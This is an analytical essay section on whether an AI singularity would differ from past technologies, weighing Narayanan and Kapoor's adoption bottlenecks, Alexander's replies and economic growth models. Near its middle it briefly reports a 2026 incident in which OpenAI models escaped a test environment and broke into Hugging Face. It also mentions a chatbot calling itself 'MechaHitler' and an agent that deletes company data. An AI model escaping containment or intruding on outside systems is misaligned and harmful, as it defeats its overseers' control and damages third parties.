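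A measure can still become infinite when no physical quantity does. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can reliably complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project argue that if AI will one day beat people at tasks of every length, this trend "must shoot to infinity in finite time". A physicist commenting on their model called faster-than-exponential trends "unphysical". That objection seems weaker for this measure, because an infinite value would only mean that no task was too long for the AI.

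One half-joking attempt to find the exact date of the singularity suggests that few measures of AI show such a pattern so far. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, Pedersen fitted hyperbolic curves to five measures and found genuine curvature towards a date in only one.

### Seeing a transition from the inside

Kelly's claim about hindsight doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. His main example is language. He retells a friend's comic story about people around a campfire 100,000 years ago, one of whom suddenly announces that they are talking. The others have no idea what he means. The scene could never have happened, because people acquired language too gradually for anyone to notice, and they needed language to describe the change. Kelly expects the next hundred years to feel similarly ordinary while "something new gathers".

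Kelly's claim seems right for changes that take many generations, because nobody alive can remember both the beginning and the end. But people can notice changes that happen within a lifetime. Modis points out that people recognised the importance of most of his milestones at once, and that some recognised the importance of nuclear energy before it arrived. The handloom weavers knew that their trade was collapsing, though they could hardly have known that their grandchildren would be much richer. So people inside a transition often see part of it but miss its full significance. Nobody would overlook a takeoff that lasted 100 hours, the fastest case that Vinge considered. Kelly's claim applies only to slow transitions, so it can't show that the singularity will be slow.

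Kelly's example of language also gives little support to the view that AI is unremarkable. Language was one of the largest changes in human history, even though nobody saw it happen. In the essay, Kelly calls the coming shift "real" and describes it as a change in the rules of the game.

When Kelly reposted the essay, a reader objected that such shifts are not about speed. In a phase transition, such as water turning to ice, the temperature can fall steadily while the arrangement of the molecules changes abruptly. Someone who appears to be Kelly replied that he had confused this kind of shift with exponential growth, and agreed that one could come "any day now". That is a large concession from the person best known for saying that the singularity never arrives. The shape of an exponential curve does not show whether there is a break.

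### Whether unpredictability marks a break

Vinge's version of the singularity needs a separate test because he defined it by our inability to foresee what follows, rather than by a rate of growth. Szabo objected that by this definition the stock market is a rolling singularity, since nobody can predict it from one day to the next. The same is true of much of the weather and social life. Since futurists already have a poor record, he asked what would be new about an unpredictable future.

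The stock market, however, is unpredictable only within limits. Nobody knows what share prices will do tomorrow, but investors have a fair idea of how much they move in a normal year. Scientists who disagree about the climate of the next century differ by only a few degrees. Vinge meant that people would be unable to predict even the limits, including whether anyone would still be alive or in charge.

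Szabo had better examples than the stock market. He doubted that many people in the 1440s imagined a society in which most could read, or that many in the early 1950s foresaw the sexual revolution. Both changed how people lived, and forecasters missed them without any singularity. They show that the difference between Vinge's singularity and ordinary surprises is one of degree, though it may still be large. Someone in the 1440s who assumed that human beings would still be running governments five centuries later would have been right. Vinge expected assumptions as basic as that one to fail, and none of Szabo's examples involves such a failure.

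People could also lose foresight gradually, with no particular date when it disappeared. They might be able to see a century ahead, then a decade, then only a year. Kurzweil describes the singularity as a horizon that is difficult to see past, but he thinks that people can still reason about what lies beyond it. Someone who believes that the future beyond the singularity is unknowable cannot also promise abundance or immortality, and a critic who accepts this cannot predict that life will go on much as before.

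Musk and Kurzweil both compare the singularity to a black hole's event horizon, which can also be a real boundary without being a noticeable one. According to the standard theory, someone who fell into a very large black hole would feel nothing unusual on crossing the horizon but could not get back out.

### Getting used to change

In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman claims that humanity has already crossed such a boundary and barely noticed. He accepts most of what Kelly says about how change looks and feels. Altman writes that progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards, but it's one smooth curve". He says people who were amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon start asking when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

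Yet he also expects that decade to be "wildly different from any time that has come before". AI might do ten years' worth of research in a year, or even in a month. People might solve high-energy physics one year and begin to colonise space the next. These forecasts are consistent with his "one smooth curve", but only if it is much steeper than the economic growth of the last century. An activity that speeds up by 2 per cent a year takes more than a century to become ten times as fast. For research to do so within a decade or two, it would have to speed up at a far higher rate than the economy grows, or at a rising rate.

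Altman has an interest in sounding calm, since his company is trying to build the technology he describes. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* treats his essay as serious but also as an attempt to persuade, starting with its title. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz liked much of the essay but complained that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. A gradual change can still end badly, so "gentle" can describe at most how the change feels along the way.

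The fact that people get used to a change is poor evidence that it was small. People compare each new thing with what they had shortly before, so a long series of modest steps can add up to a large change without surprising them much. Altman gives the example of a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago, who would look at modern jobs and think that people with plenty of food and unimaginable luxuries were playing games to amuse themselves. Office workers find their jobs normal, but their lives are still very different from the farmer's. Since 1945, people have also become used to living with weapons that can destroy a city in moments. To judge the size of a change, one has to compare how people lived before and after it, and ask what they could no longer undo.

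The ordinary feel of daily life is still slight evidence for the sceptics. Life is somewhat more likely to feel ordinary if AI will matter little, but it would probably feel ordinary in the early years of a vast change too.

Altman is more hopeful. He expects people to find new things to do, as they did after the industrial revolution. But those people were adapting to fairly slow change. When output doubles every 35 years, most people see it double about once in a working life, and each generation faces roughly the same proportional change as its parents did. On the hyperbolic curve above, someone who starts work in year 25 sees output double within 12.5 years, again within about six more, and again within about three more. With each doubling, workers would have half as long to learn new jobs, and schools and governments half as long to catch up. No society has had to adapt at such a pace,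 so the success of earlier generations is weak evidence that people could do it.

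## Whether slow adoption rules out a sudden change

Computers could become far more capable without daily life changing as quickly. Even if a laboratory doubled what its AI can do overnight, hospitals, courts and factories would still have the same staff and rules the next morning. This is the basis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because people and organisations take that long to change.

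Narayanan and Kapoor restated the argument that September in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They wrote that AI helps or harms people when someone deploys it, so many steps separate a better model from its effects, and society can intervene at each one. They don't predict that AI will stop improving. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, some of them warmed to the essay, but Narayanan and Kapoor told them they had probably misunderstood it. The quality of a new model isn't evidence for or against their view, because it shows what AI can do rather than what people do with it.

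### Four stages, each with its own limit

Economists who study new technologies usually separate three stages: invention, the making of useful products, and diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor divide diffusion in two, which gives four stages. The table is based on slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, in which Narayanan applied the stages to software.

| Stage | Example | How to measure progress | What limits the speed |
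|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Studies of how much the product helps its users | Products are less reliable than test scores suggest |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and mistakes can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person or team | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and customs change slowly |

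The limit on methods is the least certain of the four. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers neglected neural networks, the basis of today's systems, for decades. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analysed more than a billion citations and found that it is harder for new ideas to gain attention in fields that publish more papers. But the rest of the argument is meant to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

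Turning a method into a product is slow when mistakes can do serious harm. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop. A better car can drive in more places and collect more data, which makes the next version better. But this process has taken over two decades, because developers cannot let a half-trained car learn by crashing over and over. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gives two reasons for the delay. Developers must wait for real-world data, and people may refuse to be guinea pigs in the meantime.

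Much of what a worker knows was also never written down. An AI can read every medical textbook and still not know how a particular ward hands over its patients at night. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to learn many jobs separately in each industry, and sometimes in each organisation.

Adaptation is the slowest stage, and factories took about forty years to adapt to electricity. Some institutions take longer. American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the problems the delay causes. In July 2026, Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers in Seoul that adaptation to AI had not really started, even in software. In the text of his talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he guesses that if AI can write huge programs cheaply and safely, every team could have its own software, and the industry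 that sells one product to millions of customers might shrink or disappear.

Narayanan and Kapoor think no single laboratory achievement can suddenly transform the economy, because a new model advances only the methods, and the other three stages must still follow. They add that when machines take over a task, its price falls, and people turn to work that machines can't yet do. What counts as valuable therefore changes over time, so there may never be a day on which AI becomes able to do everything of economic value.

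By 2026, Narayanan had gone further and said that today's models are already good enough to transform the economy, given a couple of decades of work on everything around them. This makes the claim easier to test, because if he is right, AI's economic effects should keep growing for years even if the models stop improving.

### Software engineering as the test case

AI should have replaced people in software first, because programmers took it up early, few laws stand in the way, and a computer can check much of the work. In his interview with Mounk, Narayanan said that AI was already writing most of the code, yet the number of employed software engineers was still growing.

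His explanation, developed with Kapoor, is that writing code was never most of the job. About a third of an engineer's work is deciding what to build, which includes finding out what customers need and planning the system. Another third is execution, which means writing and fixing code. The last third is delivery, which includes testing the software, fitting it into the customer's systems, maintaining it and taking responsibility when it fails. AI has compressed execution but not the other two. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026), they write that better AI alone won't be enough to automate deciding and delivering.

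Suppose a project takes 90 hours, with 30 for coding and 30 for each of the other two parts. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the project takes 63 hours, and a team can finish 1.43 times as many projects as before. Even if coding took no time, the team could finish only 1.5 times as many. A company that dismissed nine in ten engineers because AI made coding ten times faster would have too few engineers left to do the other 60 hours of work on each project.

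But the same arithmetic also contains a warning for anyone who relies on the bottleneck.

| Hours of human work left in each project | Projects finished in the same working time |
|---|---|
| 90 | 1 |
| 60 | 1.5 |
| 45 | 2 |
| 18 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 100 |

The first 30 hours saved raise output by half. Much later, saving 9 hours, from 18 to 9, doubles it. If AI slowly learned to decide and deliver as well, output would rise slowly for years and then very steeply, even though the AI had not changed suddenly. Customers might not want a hundred times as much software, and the machines' own running time would start to matter, so real output would rise less than the table implies, but the old bottleneck would no longer prevent rapid change.

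Narayanan and Mounk disagreed about whether the human parts of the job would last. Mounk suspected that they remained only because the technology was young. Large companies want a person they can blame when a system goes down, and they are hard to reform. But new companies could organise themselves around AI from the start, with some AI agents choosing the problems and others checking the work. They could take older companies' customers without having to persuade those companies to change.

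Narayanan compares the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who controls the crane but does none of the lifting. In Seoul he also said that a world where AI systems own and run companies would be "already dystopian", whether or not the systems did what people wanted, and that laws and politics should prevent it. This is a prescription, and Narayanan and Kapoor say openly that their thesis is partly prescriptive. A limit that people ought to keep is weaker evidence about the future than one that nobody can remove. If companies without human checks earned more, their rivals would be tempted to drop theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, which is a sound reason only while it remains true.

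The evidence on jobs is encouraging so far. In a June 2026 post on the essay, the programmer Simon Willison said its first piece of good news was that the data still did not support the idea that AI is causing mass unemployment (Willison, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor examined companies that had blamed AI for layoffs, and every one was under financial pressure for other reasons. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that radiologists have adopted AI enthusiastically and that there are now more of them than before.

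Narayanan's most surprising example is translation, where AI nearly matched people almost a decade ago. He said in 2026 that the number of human translators had stayed more or less stable. Yet the 2025 essay lists translators and copywriters among the few occupations with substantial job losses. It's hard to see how both can be right unless many translators lost work without leaving the profession.

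Even a clear rise in employment among engineers would show only that AI hasn't taken over deciding and delivering, not that it never will. English horses also gained work while machines did only part of their job, and they lost it once engines could do the rest.

### The exception for a discontinuity

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that their case for slow effects would survive any speed-up in AI research. In the guide a few months later, they kept this as their main position but admitted in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely "if RSI [recursive self-improvement] is achieved". In Seoul, Narayanan included the exception in his main argument, saying that the framework was correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" and giving recursive self-improvement as his example.

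Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was about exactly this exception, so someone who grants the exception can no longer cite the history of electricity against Good. Their claim then applies only to the world before any intelligence explosion.

Narayanan also argues that recursive self-improvement wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work even if a company achieved it within a year. He says people tend to treat four things as one: AI that improves itself, AI that thinks like a person, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an AI might improve its successor only by testing thousands of small adjustments and keeping those that worked, as software has done for years. That would be very different from replacing the hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world whose ideas go into AI.

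He also argues that many obstacles lie outside the computer. Testing a new cancer drug often takes 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients. No amount of intelligence will make it possible to forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere today grow into completely different weather later.

These examples involve different kinds of obstacle. The limit on weather forecasts is mathematical and can't be changed. A drug trial is slow partly because bodies take time to respond, and partly because of recruitment, paperwork and money, which a very capable AI might help with. Whether the external obstacles would still limit an AI much better than today's depends on how many are fixed, like the limit on forecasts, and how many could be reduced, like paperwork. Narayanan says that a surprising number of tasks have limits like the one on weather forecasts,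 but he gives few other examples.

Taken literally, the word "discontinuity" also excludes growth that is smooth but extremely fast. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, works with the AI Futures Project, which forecasts this kind of growth. The group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, his reply to the original essay, Alexander agrees that there will be no single moment when self-improvement begins. He compares the growth his group forecasts to the face of Mount Everest, which is also continuous but which nobody would want to ski down. He and his colleagues expect self-improvement to take hold within two to ten years. An exception limited to sudden jumps would miss the scenario that worries them most, though Narayanan probably means to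 include it, since he names recursive self-improvement.

The two groups are closer in some respects than their titles suggest. In September 2025 they were working on a joint statement of what they agreed about, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini had organised. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can comfortably hold a position halfway between them, because the groups start from different views of how technology affects society. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor say that if their own view is wrong, it is probably completely wrong rather than slightly wrong.

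### How AI might get around the delay

Critics of the thesis have four main replies, and all of them question whether AI must wait in the queue as electricity did.

One difference from earlier technologies is that AI travels over networks that already exist, so a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but answer that "deployment is not diffusion". They argue that having access to a tool is different from using it well, and that removing the wait for access speeds up adoption only slightly. Their best evidence is that almost a year after OpenAI first released its "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

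The later release of GPT-5 fits the critics' case better. It chose automatically when to think, so users no longer had to, and the use of thinking models rose dramatically without users learning a new habit or changing how they worked. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly call this progress in products, the stage after methods, but it shows that a change made inside one company can remove a human obstacle that had seemed slow to overcome. Such a change would not remove obstacles set by law or by a hospital's procedures.

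The most far-reaching reply is that AI could help to install itself. *Lab vs. Life*, an even-handed analysis of the essay, suggests that AI might adapt to the job, whereas earlier technologies forced people to reorganise jobs around them. Factory owners had to rebuild for electricity because their buildings were designed for shafts and belts. Offices are already designed for people, so an AI that could read email, join meetings and ask questions might fit into one without any changes. Alexander compares using such an AI to a lawyer consulting a paralegal. An AI could also pick up a firm's unwritten knowledge as a new employee does. Because software can be copied, a company that had trained one excellent AI engineer could have a million of them the next day.

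The problem with this picture is reliability. Narayanan's team tested models from three leading companies, released over roughly two years, and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only 5 or 10 percentage points. He gives the example of an AI agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time. It might always succeed on the same 70 per cent of tasks, so a firm can hand over those tasks and keep the rest. Or it might fail unpredictably on three attempts in ten, whatever the task, so somebody has to check everything. Ordinary benchmarks give both agents the same score, but the difference matters to employers, few of whom would keep a worker who usually did excellent work but occasionally deleted the company's data.

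Alexander also challenges the idea that learning from the real world must take decades. A teenager can learn to drive passably in ten or twenty hours. LeCun had used the same fact to show how far AI lags behind people, but Alexander concludes that driving evidently doesn't require twenty years of practice, and that self-driving cars were slow to develop because they learned so little from each hour on the road. An AI that learned as efficiently as a teenager would avoid most of the delay. This is a good answer for skills like driving, but it depends on someone first building such an AI. It doesn't apply to drug trials, where researchers have to wait to see how patients respond.

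The remaining reply is that AI can spread outside the institutions that would slow it down. Hospitals take years to approve a tool that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and one widely used tool missed two-thirds of cases. But doctors already consult chatbots without asking permission. Alexander, who does this himself, argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI spreads and the most cautious will have little effect. He mentions the chatbot on the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. The company took it down only briefly, and millions of people went on asking it for facts.

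Competition speeds up AI adoption more in some industries than in others. A software company that takes risks with AI can win customers from a more cautious one, but a hospital that does so may lose its licence, and courts have caught lawyers citing cases that chatbots invented.

In *AI 2027*, however, the users who matter most are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and armed forces, rather than hospitals or law firms. AI companies face few regulations, know the tools better than anyone and can use a new model on the day it is finished. If AI speeds up their research, the most important change could happen inside a few companies, however long everyone else takes to adapt. Nobody ever used dynamos to design much better dynamos in a matter of months, so Narayanan and Kapoor's history gives little reason to rule out such a change.

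A 2026 incident also counts against the claim that risks come mainly from deployment. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, although no customer had chosen to use them for anything of the kind and no firm had reorganised its work around them. Running a powerful model in a test could reasonably be counted as deployment, but then a good part of deployment happens inside the laboratory, before the slower stages that were supposed to give society time to adapt.

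### What the adoption figures measure

Statistics have not settled the debate over whether AI is spreading quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that each side has grown more certain as the numbers come in. The table compares some figures from 2023 to 2025.

| Users | Figures that suggest fast adoption | Figures that suggest slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| American adults | 40% used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product | It took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours |
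| ChatGPT users | About 100 million within two months of launch | About 200 million a year later |
| Doctors | In one study, 76% used ChatGPT for clinical decisions | In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, against 11% the year before |

The figures for American adults are the most useful because they show that both sides can be right. Many people tried AI, but few used it for long. Personal computers reached only 20 per cent of adults in their first three years, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot, and people who bought one may have used it for more hours. Researchers estimated that generative AI had raised output per hour of work by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent. An economy growing at the usual 2 per cent a year gains that much in between three weeks and five months. Dividing the estimates by the share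 of work hours spent using AI shows that the researchers assumed people produced about a quarter more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the ChatGPT figures to show that curious people rush to a new product and growth then slows. But by the time Alexander replied in 2025, ChatGPT was handling a few hundred million conversations a day, so the early slowdown can't have lasted long.

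The two figures for doctors are so far apart that they must measure different things. A doctor who checks a drug dose with a chatbot might count as using it for a clinical decision, but not as asking for a second opinion. The figures for other professions are also large. According to a study that Alexander cites, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in one year, and in a large survey of programmers 62 per cent said that AI helped them write code. Neither figure measures how many hours of work moved from people to AI.

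More use of AI doesn't always produce more of what people want. AI has made it cheaper to file lawsuits, so people file more of them, and the other side needs more lawyers to respond. The law firms on both sides would be busier and would report in a survey that they had adopted AI, but it isn't obvious that anyone else would be better off. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor want to judge the last stage by economic statistics rather than by the number of users.

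These figures all describe AI systems that existed at the time. They are good evidence that those systems had not yet transformed the economy, but much weaker evidence about how quickly a better system would be adopted, because the low numbers could have two causes. Organisations may be slow to adopt any technology, in which case a better AI would spread just as slowly. Or people may already be using AI about as much as is useful given its mistakes, and would use it far more if it stopped making them.

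Narayanan provides some of the best evidence that faulty AI is the cause of slow adoption. People who hold back from using AI cite reliability as their main concern, and he suggests that those who try it without success may know something about its limits that the industry doesn't. He then lists reliability among the obstacles that a laboratory can't solve. But reliability depends partly on the model, and he hopes that it will keep improving. If unreliable models are the main reason firms hold back, a much more reliable one could spread faster than the history of electricity suggests.

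Translation, by contrast, supports the thesis. If machines have nearly matched people for most of a decade and translators still have work, then something other than quality is slowing the change, such as growing demand for translation or the need for somebody to take responsibility. More cases like this would strengthen the thesis considerably, especially tasks that AI already does reliably but organisations still give to people.

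According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan also said he would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would show that developers no longer had to build and test a separate product for each kind of work, but not that companies were ready to trust it with decisions. To judge that, one would have to look at the two parts of the engineer's job that AI has not yet affected, and see whether companies that hand them over to machines start to outperform those that don't.

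## Whether automated research sets AI apart from earlier technologies

The main reply to the argument that the singularity is nothing new is that AI could take over invention, including the design of better AI, whereas people designed every improvement to the electric motor.

The difference is partly one of degree, because electricity also helped people improve electrical technology. Inventors worked under electric light, and electrical instruments made it easier to design electrical machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that if recursive self-improvement only means that a technology contributes to its own progress, the term fits "almost any technology since the dawn of humanity". Their stricter test is whether better AI could by itself make AI progress keep speeding up if the number of researchers and the supply of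 computer chips stopped growing. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and no earlier technology has clearly had one.

### When research effort grows with technology

Their starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. One way to write it is:

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

- *A* is the level of technology, for example how much a given workforce can produce.
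- *R* is research effort, such as the number of people doing research.
- *c* is a constant that sets the units.
- λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling the research effort doubles the growth rate. It is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of technology halves the growth that the same research effort produces.

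For the American economy, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, take λ as 1 and β as 3, based on earlier research. With these values, each doubling of technology cuts the growth from a given research effort to an eighth of its previous rate. To keep technology growing at 2 per cent a year, research effort has to grow by 6 per cent a year. When people do the research, their limited number means this cannot continue for ever, and growth in technology is limited by how fast *R* can grow.

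If AI does the research and research effort rises in proportion to technology, *A* replaces *R* in the formula and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The table shows the results when λ is 1 and growth starts at 2 per cent a year.

| Level of technology | Growth rate if β = 0.5 | Year reached | Growth rate if β = 1.5 | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0 | 2% | 0 |
| 4 | 4% | 50 | 1% | 100 |
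| 16 | 8% | 75 | 0.5% | 300 |
| 64 | 16% | 87.5 | 0.25% | 700 |

Growth accelerates only when λ is larger than β. With β at 0.5, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity in year 100. With β at 1.5, progress keeps slowing even though machines do all the research. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore too strong.

Research effort could also rise faster than technology. Better machines earn money that can be spent on more machines, which can do more research. If *R* rises by *k* per cent for every 1 per cent rise in *A*, growth accelerates when *k* × λ is larger than β. For the whole economy, with β at 3, *k* would have to exceed 3. Better algorithms alone seem unlikely to achieve that, but a fully automated economy might by building more and more machines.

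AI research may be closer to the threshold than the rest of the economy. By one estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by two-thirds each year. The people and computing that go into AI research have also roughly tripled each year. From these figures, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ratio of λ to β is about 1, three times what Jones and Tonetti's values imply for the whole economy. At that ratio, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if research effort rose slightly faster than algorithms improved.

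Even a strong feedback loop takes time, as Ord pointed out about cycles of self-improvement. The model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes the delay between an improvement in AI and the extra research that results. A loop strong enough to accelerate may therefore still be too slow for an overnight explosion.

### What the last human tasks can hold back

So far the model treats research as one activity, but both research and production consist of many tasks that depend on one another. Suppose that a product needs two equally important tasks, and that output is the harmonic mean of *x* and *y*, the amounts of each that get done:

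output = 2 / (1/*x* + 1/*y*)

Both tasks start at 1, so output is 1. If a machine raises the first task, *x*, to 10, output rises to 1.82, and if it raises *x* to 100, output rises to 1.98. However large *x* gets, output never exceeds 2, because the second task, still at 1, is the bottleneck. If machines could raise both tasks to 10, output would be 10.

Economists also call such tasks weak links. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019), which treats AI as a further stage in the automation of tasks. They concluded that bottlenecks might keep growth modest no matter how good AI became at most tasks, but that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

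How much a bottleneck matters depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. The harmonic mean is the case where σ is 0.5. If machines perfect tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy, and nothing else changes, Jones and Tonetti show that output rises by this factor:

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table applies the formula to three cases that they discuss.

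| Tasks that machines perfect | Share of the economy | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that software does now | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Work that people do by thinking | one third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Everything but a last 5% | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti think σ is about 0.3. At that value, an unlimited supply of perfect software would make the country only about 1 per cent richer, and perfecting a third of the economy would add less than a fifth to output. But the last row shows how much these results depend on σ, which economists have estimated from an economy where people still do a great many tasks, and nobody has measured it in one where they do only 5 per cent.

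Jones and Tonetti asked what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. They estimate that American private business would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023. With σ at 0.1 the figure falls to 57 per cent, which still makes automation the main source of that growth. Both estimates rely on a method they call "heroic", which was to ask ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when.

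This history supports the argument that the singularity is nothing new, since it makes AI the latest stage of a process that has driven growth for decades without an explosion. Jones and Tonetti describe AI this way. But in their model, growth explodes when machines take over the last tasks, and the record of earlier stages can't show whether that will happen.

They also use the model to project future growth. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of private business, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. Average income in 2060 is then 13 per cent higher than it would have been without any acceleration, which is too small a gain to count as a singularity. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and the formula makes incomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. But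 that scenario already requires a break with the past, because it begins with growth of 4.2 per cent, about twice the American trend.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the quarrel over AI and growth to whether weak links are serious constraints. Critics can accept the arithmetic of the bottleneck argument but disagree about when automation will arrive. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a response to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor calls much of the talk sensible but predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. The bottleneck argument can't settle this disagreement by itself, because it shows what happens while humans still do some tasks, but not how long they will keep doing them.

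Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, says that computers can invert matrices (a standard calculation in science) very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He expects growth to speed up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of such weak links, the tasks that hold back overall output. But he thinks weak links may bring the dangers of AI sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. An AI that was superhuman only at software could help a criminal attack the financial system or a virology laboratory, even if it hardly raised output. Bottlenecks that limit growth are therefore not enough to show that AI will be unremarkable.

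### Looking for a singularity in economic statistics

*Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2021) sets out the signs that should appear in ordinary economic data if machines were about to replace human labour. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a typical simulation in an earlier version of the paper keeps the number of workers constant, makes capital 10 per cent more productive each year and sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital (computers and software) at 1.25. With an elasticity above 1, cheap machines can always make up for scarce workers, so a shortage of labour does not limit growth. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation stays constant.

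Nordhaus derived six tests from this model. Among other things, productivity growth should accelerate, capital should earn a rising share of income and grow relative to output, and information capital should take a growing share. Four of the six tests contradicted these expectations, and productivity growth was falling. He concluded that the singularity was not near, meaning not before 2100, according to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

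Nordhaus's tests are good evidence against claims that computers had already begun to transform the economy before the recent advances in AI, but they are weaker as a forecast. In Jones and Tonetti's main projection, growth accelerates while capital's share of income stays at about 36 per cent, so an economy could fail one of the tests and still be speeding up. When machines improve at the pace usual in private business, growth also follows the same path for the next 75 years whether or not it eventually explodes, so the statistics could look ordinary until quite late.

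The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's indicators as new figures come in. It warns that even if every indicator pointed towards a take-off, this would not prove that explosive growth was coming.

Economists already disagree about whether AI has sped up productivity growth. Fortune (2026) describes a February article in which Brynjolfsson declared that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible. Official statisticians had just cut their estimate of US jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had still grown, and more output with hardly any more workers means higher productivity. Another economist, Torsten Slok, still saw no sign of AI in the figures for employment, productivity or inflation.

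CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains why productivity figures can mislead. Output per hour can rise because people produce more or because they work fewer hours. In the 1990s boom, higher output was the main driver from the first year. Three years into the recent rise, the main driver was still falling hours, as it was in 2009, during a recession. AI could be reducing the hours firms need, but a weak labour market would produce much the same figures.

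The economist John Quiggin suggested another sign to watch, the amount that people spend on computing as it gets cheaper. If the price halves and buyers use twice as much, their spending stays the same. If they use three times as much, their spending rises by half, and if they use only 50 per cent more, it falls by a quarter. Economists describe these cases as an elasticity of demand equal to, above and below 1. Quiggin argued in *Elasticity and progress* (2005) that this elasticity would determine the future of technical progress in the long run.

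In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, John Q (2005) argued that the effect of computers on growth depends on the elasticity. If it is below 1, computers will go on doing mostly what they do now, at almost no cost, and will add less and less to growth. If it is above 1, computing will take over a growing part of the economy, and that part will improve as fast as computers do. His example was communications, where technical progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent a year to 70 per cent around 1990, once messages could travel in digital form. He thought a few years of such growth across the economy might fall short of Kurzweil's singularity but would make most economic calculations irrelevant. Steady growth can continue only if the elasticity is very close to 1, so he called that path a knife-edge.

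Quiggin reposted his 2005 writing on the subject twice in 2026. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), he joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Introducing the November repost of *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2026), he wrote that the elasticity had been so close to 1 for decades that computing's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant. If superintelligent agents became real, he expected AI to grow so fast that it would take over the economy. Otherwise, he thought it might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unchanged. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible" but added that nobody could tell for sure.

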